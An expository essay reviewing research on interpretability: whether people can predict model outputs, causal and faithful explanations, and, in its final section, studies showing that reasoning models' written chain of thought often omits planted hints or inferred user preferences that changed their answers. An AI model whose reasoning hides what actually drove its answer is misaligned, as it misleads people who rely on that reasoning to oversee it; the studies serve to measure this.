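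Barbiero and colleagues propose first reducing the input to the few facts that matter for the output. If five yes-or-no features captured everything in the image that the model uses, only 32 combinations would need checking. They call this condition information invariance. They argue that ordinary feature attribution does not satisfy it, because attribution still works with the original inputs and does not guarantee that a smaller complete set of features exists.

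But the reduction saves work only if it is sound. If one of the five features is meant to be "contains a closed loop", someone has to establish that the model's version of that feature responds only to closed loops, which again requires reasoning about images. Barbiero and colleagues recognise part of this problem by adding a separate condition that each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it has for the person.

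### New inputs, changed inputs and easy points

People can check only a small sample of inputs, so an experimenter has to choose which ones to use. The experimenter also has to decide what participants will know before they predict. In a forward test, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In a counterfactual test, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input.

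These tests can give different results for the same person. Someone who knows only that each bathroom adds $350,000 cannot predict the model's price for a new flat. But if they learn that the model's price for a one-bathroom flat is $816,000, they can predict that adding a second bathroom will raise it to $1,166,000. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a more demanding counterfactual task, in which people edit an input until the output changes. Hase and Bansal instead had people predict the outputs for ready-made edits, because that is easier on a large scale.

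A score on either test means little without a baseline. Suppose a model approves 90 of 100 loan applications. A participant who knows nothing about the model can score 90% by always guessing "yes". If another participant reads an explanation of each decision and scores 92%, the explanations have probably taught them very little. If the model had approved only 50 of the applications, always guessing "yes" would score 50%, and a score of 92% would be strong evidence that the participant had learned something about the model.

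Even when the outputs are balanced, people can score well without understanding the model. If a model labels photographs correctly 95% of the time, a person who ignores the model and correctly names what is in each picture will match it on 95% of them. To rule this out, Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. In counterfactual tests, people could also guess that an edit to the input would leave the output unchanged, so Hase and Bansal chose edits that changed the output half the time.

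The explanation can also reveal the answer. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of the forward test, people saw an input with its explanation and predicted the output. Some explanation methods state the model's predicted probability, which makes the task trivial. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and prediction.

### Running a small model by hand

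The best-known experiments on predicting model outputs date from 2019 to 2021 and used models that are tiny by today's standards. Slack and colleagues gave people the entire model. They recruited 1,000 participants online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network only three nodes wide, in random order. The tree was drawn as a flow chart. The logistic regression was a linear formula whose total is converted into a number between 0 and 1. For the regression and the network, participants received a worksheet that laid out every multiplication and addition, with blanks for the results.

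The inputs had names such as *a* and *b* and no real-world meaning, so subject knowledge could not help. Participants first ran the model on one input to get a yes-or-no answer. Then the researchers changed one of the numbers and asked for the new answer, without giving them blanks to redo the calculation. The table shows how many of the 930 participants answered correctly.

| Model | Given input | Changed input | Both |
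|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Small neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Expected from guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Every figure in the first column is clearly better than chance, so Slack and colleagues conclude that people can simulate all three models. This reading is generous because the scores may include lucky guesses. If everyone who could not complete the worksheet guessed, and half of them were right, a score of 60% would mean that only about one person in five worked out the network's answer, and 77% would mean that just over half worked out the tree's. For changed inputs, the network result was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

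Participants also saw the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as arithmetic, so the format may explain some of the tree's advantage. They took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations only for trees. Nobody could reliably handle computations with more than about 100 operations, but these all came from networks, so the experiment cannot show whether the length or the type of model caused the difficulty.

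### Learning a model from explanations

Most people who use a model never see its formula, so Hase and Bansal tested whether post-hoc explanations would help people predict a model's outputs. During in-person sessions, 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course made 2,166 predictions about two kinds of neural network. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census-style records to determine whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

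In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again, so any consistent improvement should come from the explanations. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations followed by a round with them.

Hase and Bansal compared five types of explanation:

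- LIME fits a small linear formula to the model's behaviour around one input and shows the weights.
- Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the same output when it applies.
- The prototype method shows the most similar known case.
- The decision-boundary method shows a sequence of edits that would flip the output.
- The composite combines all of these.

Before they saw any explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income. LIME raised accuracy on income by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), and prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (about 1 to 18). No other result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. The composite contained the most information but raised accuracy on income by only 0.3 points. The researchers made twenty such comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in twenty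 would look like an effect by chance even if there were none. The two positive results are therefore promising but far from secure. The intervals are also wide, so some of the other explanations may have helped by an amount the experiment was too small to detect.

One of their failed examples shows how a true explanation can be useless for prediction. The network rated a sentence that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict the network's output after "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed. The presence of "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating, but the explanation didn't indicate whether the rating would stay positive without it. After the students had seen explanations of various kinds, only 7 of their 13 responses were correct.

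Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment with image classifiers and 1,150 online participants. Each person studied five images with the classifier's labels, predicted its labels for seven new images, and repeated this twice with further images. Some participants studied only the images and labels. Others also saw a heat map from one of six attribution methods, and a control group saw maps, unrelated to the classifier, that highlighted visually striking areas. The explanations were removed during the test, so participants had to learn something general from the ones they had studied.

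The benefit of the maps depended on the task. In the first task, the classifier told wolves from huskies by the background. Averaged over the three rounds, people predicted its labels correctly 62% of the time without maps and 82% of the time after studying maps from Grad-CAM, the best method. In the second task, the classifier distinguished two families of leaves that differ in details such as their veins, and the best maps raised the average from 75% to 85%. The third task involved kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. People averaged 60% without maps and between 54% and 60% with them, and none of the six methods significantly improved their predictions.

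Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on foxes because they show which part of an image the classifier uses, but not which feature of that part. A bright patch over the ears could mean that the classifier responds to their shape, width or colour. Location was enough for wolves and huskies, because a patch over the snow shows that the classifier relies on the background. In support of this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes, and the fox regions were the most alike. Three tasks are too few to confirm the explanation, but it also fits Hase and Bansal's results, in which people often lacked the specific information they needed for the next prediction.

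Standard measures of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed, did not predict which maps would help people. To find out whether people can use an explanation, experimenters still have to test it on people.

### Predicting a language model from its own account

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, and people might be able to use its explanation of one answer to predict others. Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it does, the explanation has helped the reader predict the model's output, even though it is false that all birds can fly.

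An explanation can be sensible and factually correct but still mislead readers about what a model will output next. GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in a Muslim-majority country do not commonly eat pork. Readers would then expect it to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but when asked, it answered "no".

For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions. Where the explanation implied an answer, they recorded it as the person's prediction, and otherwise they dropped the question. They instructed the human judges to stick to the explanation wherever it was relevant and to use their own general knowledge only to fill gaps. Precision is then the share of the remaining questions on which the prediction matches the model's answer:

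precision = (questions where prediction and answer match) ÷ (questions where the explanation implies an answer)

A model could get high precision by giving explanations so narrow that they apply to almost nothing else. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions whose answers an explanation implies. For example, "Muslims do not eat pork" implies answers to fewer kinds of question than "humans do not eat meat". Hase and Bansal had addressed the same problem by having people predict every case, including those where the explanation did not help.

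On yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Precision differed little between models writing their reasoning before the answer and explaining the answer afterwards. More general explanations were no more or less precise. When the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the explanations carry some information about what a model will answer.

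But the experiment had no round without explanations, so it cannot show how much they contributed to the 77% to 84%. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a person who knew the right answers would have predicted the models' answers that often without any explanations. The 76% cannot simply be subtracted, because the follow-up questions were different, but it shows how much of such a score may come from people and models knowing the same facts. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a test designed to isolate what the explanations contribute. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, participants predict a model's behaviour before they see its explanations and again afterwards. The paper also compares several ways of producing the changed questions, including more controlled edits, since the result depends on which questions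 participants are asked about.

Asking people which explanations they like cannot replace these tests. Chen and colleagues had people rate each explanation's plausibility, meaning how factually correct and coherent it seemed, and the ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02, where 1 would be perfect). The raters agreed with one another much more, at about 0.38, so noisy ratings alone do not explain the result. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that students predicted better after seeing explanations they had rated highly. Chen and colleagues warn that training a language model to produce answers people approve of may therefore not make it more predictable.

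### Language models in place of human guessers

Experiments like these need thousands of human judgements, which researchers would like a language model to make instead. Chen and colleagues compared models' judgements with people's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the yes-or-no questions, kappa was 0.50 between pairs of people, 0.49 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.34 between GPT-3.5 and people. A second task was to predict which of two replies to an online post a model would prefer. There, kappa was only 0.27 between people and 0.30 between GPT-4 and people, so the researchers used GPT-4 as the only guesser. Precision was 85% to 86% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 92% to 93% for GPT-4's.

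These figures are harder to trust than those for the yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 matched the level of agreement between people, but people hardly agreed with each other, so matching that level shows little. When GPT-4 predicts its own choices, it may also do well because it would have made the same choice whatever the explanation said, an advantage a human reader would not have.

Chen and colleagues maintain that the standard is how well people can predict a model, even when a language model makes the predictions. A language model might pick up regularities in an explanation that no human reader would notice, and so predict the explained model very well from a text that doesn't help people, just as a computer can predict a network perfectly from its weights. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* uses both human participants and language models as judges, so the two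 can be compared on the same task.

### Predicting without understanding

Colin and colleagues hold that people understand a model's rules if they can use them to predict its output correctly. One objection is that people can often predict things they do not understand. This objection seems to apply to Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition of comprehensibility, which counts one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. By that definition, a model that always predicts the most common outcome is ideal, and so is one that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered days.

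Fürnkranz and colleagues use such examples to argue that a good model must also be convincing and fit what people already know. But neither example shows that someone can predict a model's output without understanding the model. Someone who knows the rule about odd-numbered days understands the model completely and can see that it is a terrible model of the weather.

Suppose the wolf classifier is tested only on photographs in which wolves stand in snow and huskies on grass. A person who believes that it recognises the animals will predict every label correctly but be wrong about how it works, because it relies on the snow. Colin and colleagues guarded against this by choosing examples so that the classifier got half of them wrong. Defenders of the prediction standard can reply that a sufficiently varied test will expose a person's false picture of a model. That is a good reply, but the experimenter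 has to think of including the revealing cases, and even for tiny images there are 10³⁰ possible inputs to choose from.

A person who can predict a model's output on every input may still not know how the model produces it. Suppose two programs give the same price for every apartment, but one uses the apartment formula and the other looks up each price in a table. Someone who can predict every price still can't tell which program is running. The difference matters when changing the prices, because editing the formula's number for bathrooms changes the price of every apartment with a bathroom, while editing one entry in the table changes only one price.

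Barbiero and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their January 2026 paper, calling prediction "essential (but not enough)". Many different models can meet the two-routes condition, so meeting it does not show that a person understands what happens inside the model. They add that the person must be able to reason about the model's structure, so someone who can reason only about linear relationships needs a linear model. *The Standard Interpretable Model*, a later paper by Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), starts from a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. It requires that the model and user share the meaning of their concepts, that those concepts determine the output, and that the model combines them simply enough for the user to follow. Predicting the output becomes one of the things the user may want to do with an interpretable model, rather than a separate condition.

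Being able to predict a model's outputs is a plausible requirement for understanding it, as long as the predictions can be rough. Some of Slack and colleagues' participants may have understood how to run the network but made arithmetic mistakes. A doctor who had found the asthma rule in the pneumonia model could say that adding asthma to a patient's record would lower the predicted risk, without knowing by how much. She would still seem to understand something important about the model. But if she could not predict even the direction of any change, it is hard to see what she would understand about it.

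Pan and Zhang have a stricter definition that would distinguish the formula from the table. It requires the person's results to match the model's to within δ at every intermediate step as well as at the end. They concede that nobody can write down the person's intermediate results. One person may see a handwritten 4 as two crossing strokes, another may see a plus sign with a stroke attached, and a third may recognise it without noticing any parts. In practice, Pan and Zhang show people what individual units in a network respond to and ask whether each one corresponds to anything meaningful.

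## Following how a model reaches its output

A person who can predict every price a program gives may still not know whether it uses a formula or looks them up in a table. Some definitions of interpretability therefore concern the process instead of the result. The best known is "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Molnar's textbook credits nearly the same wording to Tim Miller, but *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) takes the definition from a survey, *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (Biran and Cotton, 2017).

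Miller also adopts their distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. A justification gives reasons why the decision is good, whether or not those reasons played any part in making it. Suppose an estate agent defends the apartment model's price of $816,000 by pointing to three similar flats that sold for about that much. This may be a good argument for the price, but the formula uses only the flat's number of bathrooms and floor area. Someone who has heard only the agent's argument does not know what caused the model's output.

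The definition leaves open how finely a person has to divide the process to follow it, and what makes something a cause.

### Parts that mean something

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might select patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, which a doctor understands immediately. The requirement excludes even small models if their inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. Participants in a study by Slack and colleagues could often work through small models whose inputs had names like *a* and *b*, but none of the parts could have meant anything to them.

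The requirement is hard to meet if taken strictly. In the apartment formula, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot make sense as prices. The remaining number, −$260,000, is there to make the formula fit real apartments, but as a price it would apply only to an apartment with no bathrooms and no floor area. A person can explain what the number does in the calculation but not what it means in terms of housing, so whether the formula is decomposable depends on how much one expects of an "intuitive" explanation.

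Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure, which comes before the trained model's decision process. Lipton values it partly for systems that retrain automatically on new data, because it can give people some confidence in the next version before they see it.

### One price at three levels

A person might want to follow any of several processes behind a single output. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that some people apply "transparency" to the computational elements of an AI model and others to the model itself. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency more finely, into three kinds, for both scientific software and machine learning. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program follows. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.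 Run transparency is knowing what happened in one run, with particular data on a particular machine.

The small decision tree from earlier shows what each adds. It prices flats by whether they have more than one bathroom and whether they are larger than 1,000 square feet. Suppose it values a flat with one and a half bathrooms and about 1,300 square feet at $700,000, and the owner thinks this is far too low.

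If she knows the algorithm, she can see that $700,000 is the price for flats with at most one bathroom and at most 1,000 square feet. The tree has therefore put her flat in the wrong group on both counts, but she can't tell why from the algorithm alone. She can find the cause of the bathroom error in the code, which stores the number of bathrooms as a whole number and drops the fraction, so 1.5 becomes 1. To find the cause of the floor area error, someone has to look at the record of this particular run, which shows an input of 121 because the owner entered the area in square metres.

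Creel adds that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the training algorithm and the one it produces. If the owner also knew that training had set each of the four prices to the average sale price of the flats in that group, she would know where the $700,000 came from.

According to Creel, none of these kinds of knowledge guarantees another, and her scientific cases support this. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same mathematical model in two standard software packages. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that their field had not known about, even though they knew which model the packages were meant to compute. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the hardware and corrupt the data, a fault that nobody could find by reading the algorithm or the code.

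### Complete records and larger steps

A computer can record every operation it performs, so a complete account of the process is always available in principle. The philosopher Paul Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slow enough for a person to examine each step. Creel objects that checking a long program this way could take more than a lifetime. She also argues that someone who finished would still not know how the steps worked together or how much each contributed to the result.

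The record of an image classifier's computation might include the line "multiply 0.42 by −0.013 and add 0.27". A person could easily follow that line and millions of others, yet learn only that the computer had done its arithmetic correctly. Miller similarly argues that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is not the same as explaining a decision, since for most AI models a lay user could not be expected to understand the chain.

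Finding one route through a program that is short enough to trace doesn't help much either. Creel points out that almost any program might have such a route, such as one that leads straight to an error message. Tracing it reveals little about how the program handles other inputs.

People therefore describe the process in larger steps than individual multiplications. Creel recounts how Google researchers investigated what an image network had learned about dumbbells. They started with white noise, made random changes, and repeatedly used the network to judge which of two versions was closer to a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells, but also the forearms and biceps lifting them. "The network uses arms to recognise dumbbells" is easy to follow, and it would be very hard to extract from a list of multiplications.

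Describing the larger step is enough to identify the problem, but it is too coarse to show which part of the network adds the arms, so it can't guide a direct repair. Many artificial neurons respond to slightly different aspects of a dumbbell, and it is difficult to tell which to modify. Creel says researchers usually deal with such problems by retraining, perhaps with more pictures of dumbbells that nobody is holding.

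Some descriptions leave out the model's original steps. LIME, which fits a small linear formula around one input, might give a doctor "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the reasons for a diagnosis of flu. The diagnostic network combined hundreds or thousands of tiny factors without forming a list of symptoms. Creel calls this an "ersatz explanation" but still counts it as a partial form of functional transparency, because it describes which features matter to the diagnosis for similar patients. A doctor could use it to notice that the network had learned something strange, such as a link between toe injuries and short-sightedness.

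There may be a limit to how much an explanation of a model can be shortened without losing information. In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) argues that the complexity of a model's assumptions is the same whatever language people use to state them, and that it limits interpretability however skilled the reader is. If he is right, a short description of a complex network either omits part of the process or hides it inside the terms. The explanation "uses arms" is short because it leaves out how the network finds an arm. Someone choosing new training pictures doesn't need that detail, but someone who wants to know whether the network would mistake a table leg for an arm does.

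### Which inputs are causes

An input can correlate with a model's output without affecting it. The small tree usually predicts higher prices for flats with more bedrooms, because those flats usually have more bathrooms and more space. But the tree contains no question about bedrooms, so changing that number in a flat's record never changes the predicted price. Changing the floor area can change the price. Increasing it from 726 to 800 square feet makes no difference, but increasing it to 1,100 moves the flat into another group.

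Miller sets out a test of this sort from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In its informal version, a set of facts caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The facts and the outcome are both real.
- The outcome would not have occurred if the facts had been different.
- The set contains nothing irrelevant.

The test applies to a set of facts because changing one fact at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a lender's model approves only people who have a job and have never missed a payment, and it refuses an unemployed applicant who has missed one. The model would still refuse her if she only found a job or only had a clean payment record. It would approve her if both facts changed, so by this test the two together are the cause. If her refusal letter mentioned only the missed payment, she would expect approval once her record was clean.

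Which cause people want to hear about also depends on what they expected to happen. According to Miller, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. If a program labels a picture as a beetle, the animal's six legs are enough to explain why the program did not choose "spider", but not why it did not choose another six-legged creature. The whole causal history may be the same for both questions, but a person can follow the part relevant to one without knowing the rest.

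In a later book chapter, Miller defines a decision as explainable if someone can understand why it was made and how to change the inputs to get a different answer. The second condition brings this definition closer to the prediction standard, since a person who knows which change would reverse a decision can predict the output for at least one new input.

A cause of the model's output may still not be a cause of anything in the world. Lipton observes that the association between flu vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether a model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Some invented figures show how this can happen:

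| Group | People | Caught flu | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, vaccinated | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Old, not vaccinated | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Young, vaccinated | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Young, not vaccinated | 400 | 40 | 10% |

In both age groups, flu is five percentage points less common among the vaccinated. But most vaccinated people here are old, and old people catch flu more often. Taken together, 85 of the 500 vaccinated people caught flu (17%), compared with 65 of the 500 others (13%). A linear formula that includes only vaccination is therefore

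risk = 13% + 4 points if vaccinated

and one that also includes age is

risk = 10% − 5 points if vaccinated + 15 points if old

Both formulas are easy to follow, and each fits the data it was given. In the shorter one, changing the vaccination input from "no" to "yes" causes the output to rise by four points. A person who recognizes this has understood the model, but she would be wrong to conclude that the vaccine gives people flu.

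"The cause of a decision" therefore has to mean what produced the output inside the model. The plus sign has earlier causes, which are who got vaccinated and the decision to leave out age, but someone can follow the shorter formula perfectly without discovering either. People could likewise read the pneumonia model's rule about asthma just as easily without learning where it came from.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

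An explanation of how a model reached its output may be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Writers on language-processing systems often confuse the two.

Suppose a lender serves two districts and uses a model that considers only the applicant's address, approving everyone in the north and refusing everyone in the south. A separate program writes the refusal letters. It was trained on loan officers' letters, so it gives the kinds of reasons they give. A southern applicant with a low income receives a letter saying her income is too low for the loan.

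The letter is convincing, and even a reader who compares it with the lender's other decisions might not catch the mistake. Suppose each district has 50 applicants, and 45 of those in the north but only 5 of those in the south have high incomes. The rule "refuse people with low incomes" then matches the model's decision for 90 of the 100 applicants, even though the model never uses income. The model would still refuse this applicant if her income were ten times higher, and it would approve her if she lived in the north with the same income.

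Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending and believes the explanation shows how the model reached it. Miller allows that persuading people could sometimes matter more than giving them the true cause, for instance when an explanation that is less likely to be true but more convincing would lead them to act in some positive way. He notes that the explanation is then meant to win the user's trust, while the user wants to understand the decision. Such an explanation doesn't help someone follow the process, even if it has good effects.

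An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier that comes with a heat map of the words that supposedly mattered. When the classifier is right, the map highlights random content words, and when it is wrong, the map highlights random punctuation. Users would trust the sensible-looking maps more and so do better at their task, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output. The maps would therefore score well in an experiment that measured only users' success.

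### How researchers test faithfulness

A common test is to erase the parts of an input that an explanation marks as most important and see whether the output changes. Researchers can also keep only those parts and see whether the output stays the same. The letter about income would fail both tests, since the model's decision depends entirely on the address.

But erasing inputs one at a time can also make a true explanation look false. The unemployed applicant with a missed payment would still be refused if only one of those problems were removed, so each would seem irrelevant. The test works best if different parts of the input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this independence as an assumption behind much of this work, though they do not necessarily endorse it.

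They also find that tests comparing models assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under that assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they always agree. The two programs that price every flat identically, one by formula and the other from a table, are a counterexample. A method that described one as multiplying and adding and the other as looking up an entry would be right about both but would fail the test. Comparing outputs can reveal some unfaithful explanations, but it cannot establish that an explanation describes the process correctly.

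Jacovi and Goldberg also want to keep human judgements of quality out of tests for faithfulness. They argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they wouldn't need the explanation. This seems right for a large network that nobody understands, but it is less convincing for models that researchers build to use a known rule, like the lender's, because people can compare an explanation with the rule directly. An explanation method that succeeds on such a model might still fail on a network whose process nobody knows.

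### Partial accounts of a black box

Rudin argues that a stand-in for a black box must be unfaithful to it somewhere, because a perfect stand-in would make the original unnecessary. Leblanc draws the broader conclusion that explanations of black boxes are "necessarily wrong". Jacovi and Goldberg reach a similar conclusion by treating an explanation as an approximation, which loses information and so will differ from the model's real reasoning for some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find.

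The argument is strong against a stand-in that is supposed to match the model everywhere, because only a complete account has to be as complicated as the original. A partial account can still be true. For example, "The model would have approved this applicant if she had lived in the north" can be true of a lender's system even though it leaves out nearly everything about that system.

Defenders of simplified accounts can also grant that these accounts are partly false. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) compares simplified stand-ins for complex systems to scientific models and recalls the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful. A physicist who ignores air resistance can still predict the first few swings of a heavy pendulum well. Similarly, trained professionals can use a stand-in to predict what a complex system will decide, answer "what if" questions,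 and see how the system might break. The paper calls such a stand-in a "do it yourself kit" for explanations, but considers giving people the kit as the explanation itself more difficult than necessary.

Unlike a physicist who ignores air resistance and knows roughly when it starts to matter, someone who uses a stand-in for a black box often doesn't know what it leaves out or for which inputs it fails. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg suggested measuring faithfulness by degree, so that researchers could say a method is faithful enough for some tasks or kinds of input but not others. They left developing such a measure as a challenge to the field.

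They also deny that an interpretable model needs no checking. Some researchers had treated attention, the part of a language network that weights the words in its input, as a built-in explanation of the output. Others then trained networks that gave the same predictions with different attention weights, which cast doubt on whether the weights showed the reasoning. This problem matters for a model in which only one component is readable, but not for the apartment formula, where people can read the whole computation.

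How much unfaithfulness is acceptable in an explanation depends on what it is used for. For the two-district lender, the false rule about income predicts 50 refusals among the 100 applicants, the same number the model makes. A manager could safely use the rule to decide how many refusal letters to print. But an applicant who followed it would spend years trying to raise her income, and an inspector who relied on it to check for discrimination by district would find none.

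## Following the process in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs the whole text so far through its layers once, adds the new token to the end, and repeats. A person who wants to follow how it reached an answer can examine both the computation inside the network during each pass and the written reasoning that most leading models now produce before they answer.

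Written reasoning differs from a post-hoc explanation because it goes back into the model as input. Once the model has written "6 + 9 = 15", it can use the 15 in every later pass, so the text can be part of the process as well as a description of it. But the model doesn't have to use what it has written. It could compute an answer during the first pass and then write an argument for it that is plausible but not faithful to that process.

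### Planting a hint

To detect when a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer, researchers usually plant a known influence in the prompt. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer credited to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention the features.

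The best-known version is a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
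4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint and relies on it.

The questions came from two standard collections, MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, metadata that listed the answer, and grading code that contained it. According to Young, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

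Models also change their answers at random, so the Anthropic study corrected for chance. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. When given hints, it switches to the hinted option on 30 questions and to one of the two other options on 10. If random switches spread evenly, each of those two options received 5, and the hinted option probably also received 5 by chance. The hint then accounts for only 25 of the 30 switches. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 cases, the model scores 10 out of 25 (40%) instead of 10 out of 30 (33%).

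A low score is strong evidence that the text leaves out causes of the answer, but a high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness. It shows only that the text mentions the one cause the researchers planted, and the rest of the reasoning could still be invented.

### Newer models and different judges

Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and size had little to do with it. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

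| Hint | What the model sees | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that it chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag that lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| Grader | A statement of which option the grading system expects | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access | A claim that someone broke into the answer key | 79.4% |

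The hints were much less visible in the final answers, which are all that many people see. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, referred to the hint in 93% of its reasoning but in none of its answers.

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's 39%. His hints were more explicit, which may explain some of the difference. The choice of judge, the other language model these studies use to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint, probably matters too. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication from the nonprofit Redwood Research, scored the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts with two judges. Claude Opus 4.8 rated them far more faithful than Anthropic had reported, while the much older Claude 3 Opus gave a score close to Anthropic's. Nobody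 has established which judge is right, so a 30-point difference between two studies may not reflect any difference between the models tested.

Comparisons within one study are safer. The Redwood replication covered thirty models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic had reported for several earlier models that hint tests no longer worked because the models had largely stopped using the hints. In the replication, every model still followed the hints to some extent. They were also all more faithful when the hint was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points.

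Part of that gap comes from the test itself. A right hint counts only on questions the model first got wrong, and on a second attempt the model sometimes finds the right answer without using the hint. It then appears to have hidden a hint it never used. When the Redwood project removed the questions where this could have happened, the median gap fell to 19 points. An automated system carried out the experiments based on a person's ideas, and the researcher who wrote up the experiments was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

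The newest OpenAI models in the replication followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely acknowledged them. But OpenAI and Google show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, as Anthropic now does for its newer models, so the summaries may have left out acknowledgements in the full reasoning.

Planted hints are also more conspicuous than most of the influences on a model in ordinary use. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested influences closer to those in everyday work. In one of their scenarios, a model with information about the user's politics gives an opinion on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. The information is either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as browsing history, that the model has to infer it from. It arrives either in the user's message or through a tool,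 as when a model looks up someone's email.

Gema and colleagues measured how often, when an answer followed the user's preference, the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. Mentioning the preference alone did not count. If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and the reasoning includes such a decision in 20 of those, the rate is 40%. On all 15 models, the rate was lower when the model had to infer the preference than when it was stated, and lower when the information came through a tool than when it came in a message. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. A person who reads the reasoning is therefore least likely to learn about an influence that the model picked up while working.

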